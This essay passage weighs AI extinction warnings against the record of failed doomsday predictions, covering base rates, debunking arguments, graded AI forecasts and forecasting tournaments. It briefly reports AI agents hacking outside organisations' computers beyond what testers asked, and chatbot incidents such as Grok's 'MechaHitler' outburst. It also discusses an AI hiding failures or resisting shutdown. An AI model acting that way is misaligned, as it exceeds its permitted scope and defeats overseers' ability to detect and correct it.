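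| Fixed date | Yes | Within ten years | Within a decade or two | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Extrapolated trend | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the timing |
| Missing adaptation | Does not apply | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Expert dissent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit to the claimant | Little | Little | Some | Little | Some | Some |

"Missing adaptation" means the forecaster didn't allow enough for people changing what they do. Snow gets "partly" because he allowed for a treaty but not for better safeguards on the weapons.

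**Revealed source.** Nobody in the AI debate claims to have learned of the danger from a vision or a holy book. Critics who call the fear religious are talking about where the idea came from or why it appeals to people, which is a separate question from whether anyone cites revelation as evidence.

**Fixed date.** Most AI extinction warnings have no deadline, and Palladium notes that Yudkowsky refuses to give specific dates and objects to other people's timelines. Jacob Coxon's "end of the decade" is a loose deadline, and the title *AI 2027* looks like one.

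**Extrapolated trend.** Forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive soon usually depend on recent progress continuing. Hughes cites historians of technology who say Kurzweil ignores trends that stalled. People disagree about how much of the AI warning depends on the trend. Ehrlich's whole case was that population would keep outgrowing food, whereas the argument that people would struggle to control a machine much cleverer than themselves does not depend on how quickly anyone builds it.

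**Expert dissent.** About half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. Landau-Taylor gives such surveys no weight, citing an argument by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock that pooled forecasts of events like this are uninformative. If he is right, critics can't cite the survey's doubters as evidence either.

**Benefit to the claimant.** Andreessen compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which was supported by sincere Baptists and by bootleggers who profited from it. He argues that AI companies would gain from rules that kept out competitors, and that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed a link that Andreessen gave as evidence of people being paid to attack AI, and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits as well as some concerns. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests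 in AI companies. He concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer.

The entry for missing adaptation needs a longer explanation, because it may be what caused most of the secular failures.

### Which features caused the errors

A feature that all the failures share does not predict failure if successful forecasts share it too. Hubbert's forecast for the United States had a date, an extrapolated curve and many expert critics, and it came true. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer also faced criticism from experts. So these features are poor grounds for dismissing a warning, although each can be a reason to look more closely.

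AI warnings do not share the defect in Miller's source that explains his failure. The numbers he took from the Book of Daniel had no connection to the fate of the earth, so he would have been wrong however carefully he calculated.

Naming a date mostly makes an error easier to see, but it also makes the claim less likely to be true. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in the next century, spread evenly over the years, should give any particular year only about 0.5%. Forecasters who confidently name a year therefore claim to know much more than those who say only that the danger exists.

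Ehrlich and the peak oil forecasters were wrong mainly because they extrapolated trends that would continue only if people carried on as before. Farmers planted better wheat, parents had fewer children, and oil companies learned to drill in shale. Similarly, the prediction that Y2K would end modern society failed partly because programmers repaired the important systems.

People could adapt in these cases because the harm came in small, visible amounts. They could see from a high oil price or a failed test that something was wrong while they could still act. Whether AI belongs with these cases depends largely on whether people will get similar warning.

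In an interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that he expects people to learn from those lesser failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how a future system might fail, and they compare waiting for trouble to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. They also say that people are wrong to trust that they can adapt as they have before, because AI progress is exponential and unpredictable. This last argument relies on extrapolating a trend, so it has the same weakness as Ehrlich's.

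Shah's view is closer to the historical pattern, but it depends on people being able to notice early failures and to undo the damage or at least stop it from growing. The wrong results from the Down's syndrome tests in 2000 went unnoticed for months, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after a ban. If a capable AI system concealed its failures, or if nobody could switch it off, at least one of these conditions would fail, and the success of farmers and oil companies would be a poor guide to the outcome.

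A simple calculation shows why adaptation matters more here than extrapolation:

P(doom by a given date) = P(very powerful AI by then) × P(doom by then | very powerful AI by then)

Suppose someone puts the first term at 50% and the second at 20%, which gives 10%. If they halve the first term because of the history of failed extrapolations, the result is still 5%. To get down to 1%, they would also have to cut the second term to 4%, and they would need a reason to think people would notice the danger and deal with it in time. Ehrlich's failure is relevant to the second term only if AI gives people comparable warning.

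AI doom therefore fits much better with the secular warnings about technology than with the religious dates, which leaves a critic with very few cases. The expired secular predictions of the end of humanity or civilisation described so far come from four sources: Baldwin, Bertrand Russell, Ehrlich and the people who expected Y2K to destroy modern society. If each source counts once, Laplace's rule gives 1/(4 + 2), or 17%, and the 95% upper bound is 53%. A proper search would find more cases, and with only four the 17% mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. But to get the 0.5% that comes from two hundred claims, a critic has to count Miller, Camping and scores of others like them, whose predictions failed for a reason that does not apply to AI.

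## Checking the record of AI warnings so far

A more direct test of AI warnings is whether the people who give them have made failed predictions before. Some have been predicting technological catastrophe since the late 1990s, so a few of the dates they predicted have passed.

### A search for failed predictions

The journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". In early 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, looked up five public versions of this complaint and found that none cited a failed prediction.

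The author then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one. People instead sent demands for strict regulation, an old claim by the protest group StopAI that the author could not verify, and complaints that Eliezer Yudkowsky won't commit to a date.

The same post checked investor Sarah Guo's claim that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The author found nobody who expected either invention to wipe out humanity, though Victorian doctors did warn that railway travel could drive passengers mad.

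This was a weak search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, the author's followers mostly share the author's concerns, and the author thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years. Still, critics had good reason to reply if they knew of a failed prediction, so the lack of replies is some evidence that there isn't one. The author also accepted that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

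### Yudkowsky's early dates

The search covered only predictions of catastrophe from AI, so it left out the best evidence against the people who make them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected dramatic predictions that Yudkowsky had made since his youth, two of which have clearly expired.

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. To avoid this, he proposed building a superintelligent AI first. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

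Both forecasts of when a technology would arrive failed. The extinction claim should be scored differently, because it depended on nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence, and neither arrived. The 2001 forecast was a hope rather than a warning, and Yudkowsky called it "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels", but its latest date, 2020, passed without any such AI.

Garfinkel's next example is a prediction without a deadline. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and companies have since needed enormous amounts of both. Yudkowsky was badly wrong to expect this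 from a few programmers in a basement. His broader idea that AI would speed up AI research looks stronger now than when Garfinkel wrote, though so far the speed-up has come in companies with huge data centres.

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked. Later, in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had used the ones that came to mind first, and that he had not given enough support for his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills. This seems right, and it matters here because Yudkowsky now gives AI doom a probability close to 100%. Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat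 anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is a reason to discount the two predictions whose dates have passed somewhat, but he was already working full time on the danger he was predicting.

### Precautions and proposals

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was taking a precaution against ordinary misuse, and nobody there had predicted that GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe, though critics remember it as the model that was "too dangerous to release".

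Proposed danger thresholds are a better case for the critics. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetical operations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits of these models, and wanted developers to stop work on any that they could not prove trustworthy. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text the model learns from). Meta's largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

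6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

Llama 2 was eight times over the lower limit, and Meta had released it before The Future Society published its report. No disaster followed. People can propose a threshold without predicting that the first model to cross it will be catastrophic. But they presumably see some real danger in the models they want to regulate strictly, so a long series of harmless models above the threshold counts a little against their judgement.

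| Case | Kind of claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 (Yudkowsky, 1999) | Prediction about technology | Failed |
| Extinction if nanotechnology comes first (same essay) | Conditional prediction | Condition not met |
| AI beyond human level by 2020 (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Prediction about technology | Failed |
| GPT-2's staged release (OpenAI, 2019) | Precaution | Not a forecast |
| Six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 (open letter, 2023) | Policy proposal | Not a forecast |
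| Strict rules above 10²³ operations (The Future Society, 2023) | Policy proposal | Not a forecast, though the line was too low |

### Forecasts of what AI can do

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much easier for critics to score because it is a detailed scenario with numbers in it. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario reads like a garbled but reasonable history of the years that followed.

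In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. Overall, its numerical measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The slow rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, surprised the team. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual gain was about a fifth of that, to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

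Some scores depend on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had shared, whose curve contained an error. The lower figure is fairer because readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall mark to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise doesn't show that the scenario had become more accurate. They judged the section on automated coding in early 2026 "very on-point". The section on the middle of the year was "more of a miss", since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was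 in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

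Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday research than on benchmarks, and that the gap between real work and the *AI 2027* forecast is widening. This is a serious objection to the scenario, which depends on AI doing real research. His finding doesn't directly conflict with METR's estimate, since AI can speed up people's work without handling long tasks alone.

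Other people who have warned about AI have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be a fair sample. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider range of people with the last eighteen months of progress. Most forecasters, including AI experts, had expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

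People who warn about AI have a decent but uneven record of predicting its capabilities. Yudkowsky's early forecasts gave dates that were far too soon. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, but it has been mostly right about the direction.

### Forecasts of how AI will behave

Many people who warned about AI predicted that capable systems would pursue their goals by means nobody intended or allowed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests. The tests were of hacking ability, so the agents were doing roughly the kind of thing the testers had asked for, but against targets the testers had not asked them to attack. The general prediction came true, but it was vague and undated, so it deserves less credit than a precise forecast would.

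*AI 2027* was more specific and, if anything, too optimistic. It predicted that in late 2025 an AI would lie in a few "rigged demos", but that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The *AI 2027* team lists this as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it.

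In the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. A year without incidents therefore doesn't show that a system is safe.

### Mass harm

No AI system has killed large numbers of people or taken lasting control from humans. Warners who were right about capabilities and misbehaviour have therefore been right only about earlier steps in the argument:

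P(doom) = P(AI becomes very capable) × P(it misbehaves seriously, if so) × P(doom, if both)

Suppose a worried person put these terms at 50%, 50% and 20%, which gives 5%. If the first two become certain, the estimate rises to 20%. A sceptic who agreed about the first two terms but put the last at 0.1% would go from 0.025% to 0.1%. Both should quadruple their estimates, but they still differ by a factor of 200 because they have seen no direct evidence about the last term. In practice the increase should be smaller, since today's systems are less capable, and their misbehaviour less serious, than the argument requires.

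A good record on the first two terms is some reason to listen to the same people about the last, but a limited one, because enthusiasts who expected equally fast progress and no disaster have predicted capabilities just as well. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the world's population would keep growing quickly through the 1970s, but he was wrong about how many people would starve.

### Warnings that expire by 2030

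Critics complain that nobody can ever prove a person wrong who gives no date or only a 10% chance. This is fair about undated claims. Yudkowsky gives no date, so a year passing without catastrophe doesn't prove him wrong, and he shouldn't get credit for it either. Claims of a 10% chance by a deadline can lose a little credibility each time a deadline passes without catastrophe, and their authors can usually name signs that would appear earlier.

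Several warnings and forecasts do have dates. Some of the company leaders' dates below come from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the 2024 predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

| Source | Claim | How firm | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AGI | Stated as a deadline | End of 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | A disaster kills very many people, or the government is overthrown | "Reasonable chance" | May 2027 |
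| Ajeya Cotra, November 2026 | Extreme superintelligence | What some evidence "naively implies" | November 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI | "Strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Humanity loses control of the future | Realistic but unlikely | End of 2027 |
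| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | About 50% | 2030 |

Only Christiano, Mowshowitz and Coxon are talking about mass harm, and all three hedge. If 2030 arrives safely, critics can count a few more failed warnings, though none that were stated as certain. The recent warnings are also not independent of each other, since many people revised their forecasts after the same METR report, and Mother Jones notes that Christiano and Cotra are married.

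The capability forecasts will be a stronger test. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that he would be surprised if nothing close to an automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. If nobody does and there is still nothing close by then, people who rely on the warners' judgement should trust it less. Mowshowitz also says that "past predictive failures are not what is important". That is true of the danger itself, but past failures do affect how far to trust someone's forecast of it.

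The AI Futures team's forecast dates also got later during 2025, then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Scorers should keep every version, as with Miller's dates, and treat them as linked. They should also decide now what would count as a deliberate slowdown. Otherwise, if superhuman AI researchers haven't arrived by the end of 2027, the two sides will argue about whether the forecast failed or its condition was never met.

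## Judging the genetic-fallacy reply

Some critics treat an explanation of why people believe in AI doom as a reason to disbelieve it, without checking how any forecast turned out. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) describes "the end of the world is nigh" as one of humanity's oldest "catch cries", and adds that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that humans are probably the only species that fantasises about its own extinction, and that people's views on AI may depend on how deeply they absorbed *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor writes that the demand for technological apocalypses seems to far exceed the supply.

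Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it uses the cause of a belief to undermine it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which for AI becomes:

1. People believe in AI doom because humans have an old appetite for stories about the end of the world.
2. That appetite produces such beliefs whether or not they are true.
3. So people who believe in AI doom are not justified in believing it.

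The usual reply is that this is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of examining the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because they have since measured it, even though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry. Kahane's example is a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, rejecting what Marx wrote requires finding a flaw in his reasons.

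### When a belief's origin is evidence

The reply is right about Kekulé and Marx, but a belief's origin sometimes does matter. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) starts with a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. If he believed it only because he had always wanted Tom to have a son, that wish would cause the belief without giving him a reason for it.

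Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" if its results don't depend on the truth. His clearest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she remembers how she formed the belief, she should give it up. Self-interest, vanity and pessimism can also be off track. If attraction to apocalyptic ideas would make people warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of danger.

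The argument works only if the off-track cause explains the belief so completely that good reasons played no part. An off-track cause somewhere in a person's history is not enough. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. An engineer who became interested in AI because of *The Terminator* and then spent ten years studying machine learning may now believe in the danger for reasons that have nothing to do with the film. Or the film may still be making weak reasons look strong to her, in which case she is rationalising.

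Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, our sharing it is no reason to think it justified, though it might be. Similarly, if an appetite for doom would have led half of AI researchers to give at least a 10% chance of extinction whether or not they had good reason to, a critic can ignore the survey that found this but still has to answer any argument that does not rely on it.

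White doubts that an unflattering explanation of a belief does much by itself to undermine it. This seems right when the explanation is only that some irrelevant factor played a part, since that is true of nearly every belief. It is less convincing when there is good evidence that the factor would have produced the belief regardless.

### How old is the appetite?

The debunking argument's first premise is a claim about history and psychology, and the evidence for it is mixed. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, says that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. According to Palladium, some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public hardly noticed.

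If belief in human extinction came from an ancient appetite for it, the belief should have spread much earlier. It spread instead after the First World War had shown people what industrial weapons could do, which suggests that they were responding at least partly to evidence. A critic can answer that the appetite is for upheaval in general, and that it used to take the form of belief in the Last Judgement. That explanation fits the history, but it is very hard to test because such an appetite could take any form.

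Landau-Taylor's better evidence is that people have sometimes kept the conclusion while replacing the reasons for it. After 1945 they feared that nuclear explosions alone would end civilisation. In 1950 Leo Szilard publicised the idea of a cobalt bomb, designed to leave fallout that would stay lethal for years, and people came to fear that radiation would kill everything. When that fear faded, they began to fear nuclear winter instead. If the same people keep a belief each time they lose their reason for it, the reasons are probably rationalisations. But Landau-Taylor is describing a whole society over forty years, in which different people may have held each view and the weapons were real throughout.

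Eliezer Yudkowsky is a more direct case, since his confidence in doom has not fallen even though powerful AI came from enormous data centres rather than a few programmers in a basement. His defenders can fairly say that his main argument never depended on who built the AI.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, proposes a different cause, calling AI doom a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry has helped spread the idea but did not invent it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, decades before any company could profit from saying so, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The two explanations also compete to some extent, because if recent marketing explains much of the belief, an ancient appetite for doom explains less of it.

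### Reasons that people can check, and reasons they cannot

A belief's origin matters less when there is something else to judge the belief by. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, describes a fear that astronomers could check. The ancient Stoics thought that worlds regularly ended in catastrophe. Schliesser thinks Seneca's account of Stoic astronomy is almost certainly why readers of Newton asked so early whether the solar system was stable.

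Evidence also supported the worry. Old and new observations suggested that Jupiter was speeding up and Saturn was slowing down. If this continued, Jupiter would eventually spiral into the Sun and Saturn would drift away. A debunker could have said that people feared this only because they had read Seneca. That might have been true, but it would not have been evidence about Jupiter's orbit.

Laplace found the explanation in 1785. Jupiter goes round the Sun in 11.862 years and Saturn in 29.457, so five of Jupiter's orbits take almost exactly as long as two of Saturn's. The planets therefore pull on each other in a nearly repeating pattern, and the effect builds up for centuries before it reverses. The full cycle lasts

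1 / (5/29.457 − 2/11.862) ≈ 880 years

The drift was temporary, and the fear eased. But the fear had some basis, because simulations that Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published in 2009 gave about a 1% chance that Mercury's orbit will become unstable enough for a collision within five billion years.

Joshua Mhlakela's vision of Jesus returning in September 2025 is at the other extreme. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* contrasts personal revelations like this with evidence anyone can examine. The vision was Mhlakela's only reason for the date, and nobody else could inspect it. If people have such visions whether or not the end is near, his vision does not support the date, and dismissing the claim because of its origin is not a fallacy.

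The case for AI doom falls between the two. Researchers can test how existing systems behave, but nobody can yet test the claim that a machine far more capable than today's would defeat every attempt to control it. Schliesser thinks no facts we are likely to discover could end the dread, because AI systems may soon build their successors in ways people cannot follow in time. Mechanize complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute.

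Both criticisms are slightly overstated, since a long series of increasingly capable systems that stayed under control would be some reassurance. But the argument eventually depends on an intuition about how such a machine would behave. Kahane says that debunking arguments are strongest in cases like this, where no further reasons can be given, so a critic can legitimately ask what produced the intuition.

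### Why origin keeps some weight

The best reply to the charge of genetic fallacy is that most people cannot properly examine the reasons for a claim. Ballantyne (2015) begins *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* by observing that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. Few readers can check a book-length argument about machine learning, so it makes sense for them to ask who finds it convincing and why.

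An appetite for doom might also affect which arguments seem convincing, even to experts. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from their premises. The students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

In a long argument, small errors of this kind multiply. Suppose AI doom depends on six steps, and an unbiased reader would give each one a 65% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The probability of all six is 0.65^6, or about 8%. A reader who is slightly too easily persuaded gives each step 80% and gets 26%. The second reader's error would be hard to notice at any single step, but it makes the final estimate more than three times as high.

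In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander accepts part of this. He agrees that we sometimes have enough circumstantial evidence that a process unrelated to the truth produced a belief, and that we should then doubt the belief even if it still seems convincing. But he thinks merely learning of a possible bias should rarely change our minds much.

### Biases in the other direction

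Alexander mainly objects that anyone can find a bias on either side of any question. People might support colonising the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology. People can also easily make up a bias on the spot, and they notice biases that hurt their own side far more readily. When experimenters showed partisans a video about Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, each side thought it favoured the other.

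The views of AI doom's critics are just as easy to explain away. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* attributes the public's calm to "the banality of risk", comparing people to a smoker who knows the harm and carries on. Psychologists use the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to assume that life will continue as usual. Another commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* often hears the doomsday-prophet argument from religious people, and suspects them of assuming that nothing truly terrible can happen unless it is meant to. Mechanize is an AI company, so it has as much financial reason as Andreessen to play down the danger.

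In the six-step example, an overly complacent reader might give each step 50% and get 1.6%, about a fifth of the correct figure. Correcting only for the appetite for doom would lower that estimate even further.

Commercial interest is an especially unhelpful explanation because critics use it to dismiss both alarm and reassurance. Salon suggests that the alarming talk may be meant to support share prices, but a company that called its products harmless would invite the same suspicion. AI researchers are also both more biased and better informed than outsiders, as Alexander points out people closest to an issue tend to be. He adds that we switch between trusting such people more and trusting them less without any clear principle.

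### Measuring the biases

Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a bias if it tells people something surprising, if someone can quantify the bias, or if a less biased source exists. Drug trials meet these conditions. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that industry-funded studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and doctors can look for independent trials instead. There seems to be no comparable figure for how much either the appetite for apocalypse or normalcy bias affects people's views on AI.

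Researchers could give two groups the same evidence about an AI system, then show one group an argument that the system is dangerous and the other an equally strong argument that it is safe, to see whether readers are more forgiving of one conclusion. They could also track people's estimates before and after they join or leave AI companies, though many who leave will already have been worried.

The most useful test would be to score forecasts against outcomes. Warners are too pessimistic if events they give a 30% chance happen only 12% of the time, and sceptics are too complacent if events they give a 5% chance happen 12% of the time. The evidence so far is mixed. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent AI progress, which looks like normalcy bias, whereas Rode and Fischbeck's 48 failed climate predictions look like an appetite for doom. Neither result shows which bias is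 larger when people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Until someone measures this, people can at least look for the bias in themselves, which Alexander considers the most valuable use of such arguments. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he seeks out good communist arguments. Similarly, someone who has always enjoyed stories about the end of the world could read the best case against AI doom, and an investor in AI could read the best case for it.

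Another advantage of scoring forecasts is that it doesn't depend on where anyone's beliefs came from. A critic who distrusts Harold Camping because all his dates failed is not committing the genetic fallacy, since a record of errors is direct evidence about how reliable he is. The charge does succeed against critics who call people who fear AI a doomsday cult and offer no further argument. When critics cite a documented error rate, the people giving the warnings have to show that the count is wrong or doesn't apply to them, or give reasons that others can check without having to trust them.

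## Combining the base rate with evidence about AI

A base rate is a starting point that readers have to adjust for what is known about AI. Experienced forecasters have tried to estimate the risk, and one of their attempts produced the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 that sceptics often quote.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages. Prizes went to people who explained their reasons well.

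The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but it could also reward people for knowing what their friends think, even if their friends are wrong.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
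|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither outcome includes a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to machines, so these figures cover only part of AI doom.

Forecasters who gave low figures mostly argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, because millions of people live in deserts, in jungles and on small islands, and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others expected people to fight back, governments to regulate AI, and armies to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Some doubted that existing methods would produce a powerful enough AI.

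The forecasters did cite failed predictions, but about AI rather than the end of the world. Teams noted that AI had missed forecast dates before, and one named Ray Kurzweil. Two forecasters wanted to give Eliezer Yudkowsky's views little weight, partly because of his record of incorrect predictions. Another team called extinction very unlikely on any reading of "the base rate", apparently meaning how rarely anything kills nearly everyone. None of the reasons Hadshar quotes mentions a religious prophet, Paul Ehrlich or any other failed forecast of doom. The 0.38% is a separate estimate, based largely on how hard humanity would be to destroy, so a critic can't present it as what skilled forecasters concluded from two thousand years of failed predictions.

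The tournament had weaknesses on both sides. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members often worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. One participant recalled a teammate who thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

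The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of a percentage. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested this.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed any participant's mind. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

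### The 2023 follow-up

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was too little. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how they recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" people who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise the other's view and look for evidence that might change their minds.

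The sceptics and the concerned group were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Persuasion does not explain all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth did so after learning more about the base rate at which other species died out after humans appeared.

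The two groups could describe each other's arguments well, and they agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic expecting this in 2450.

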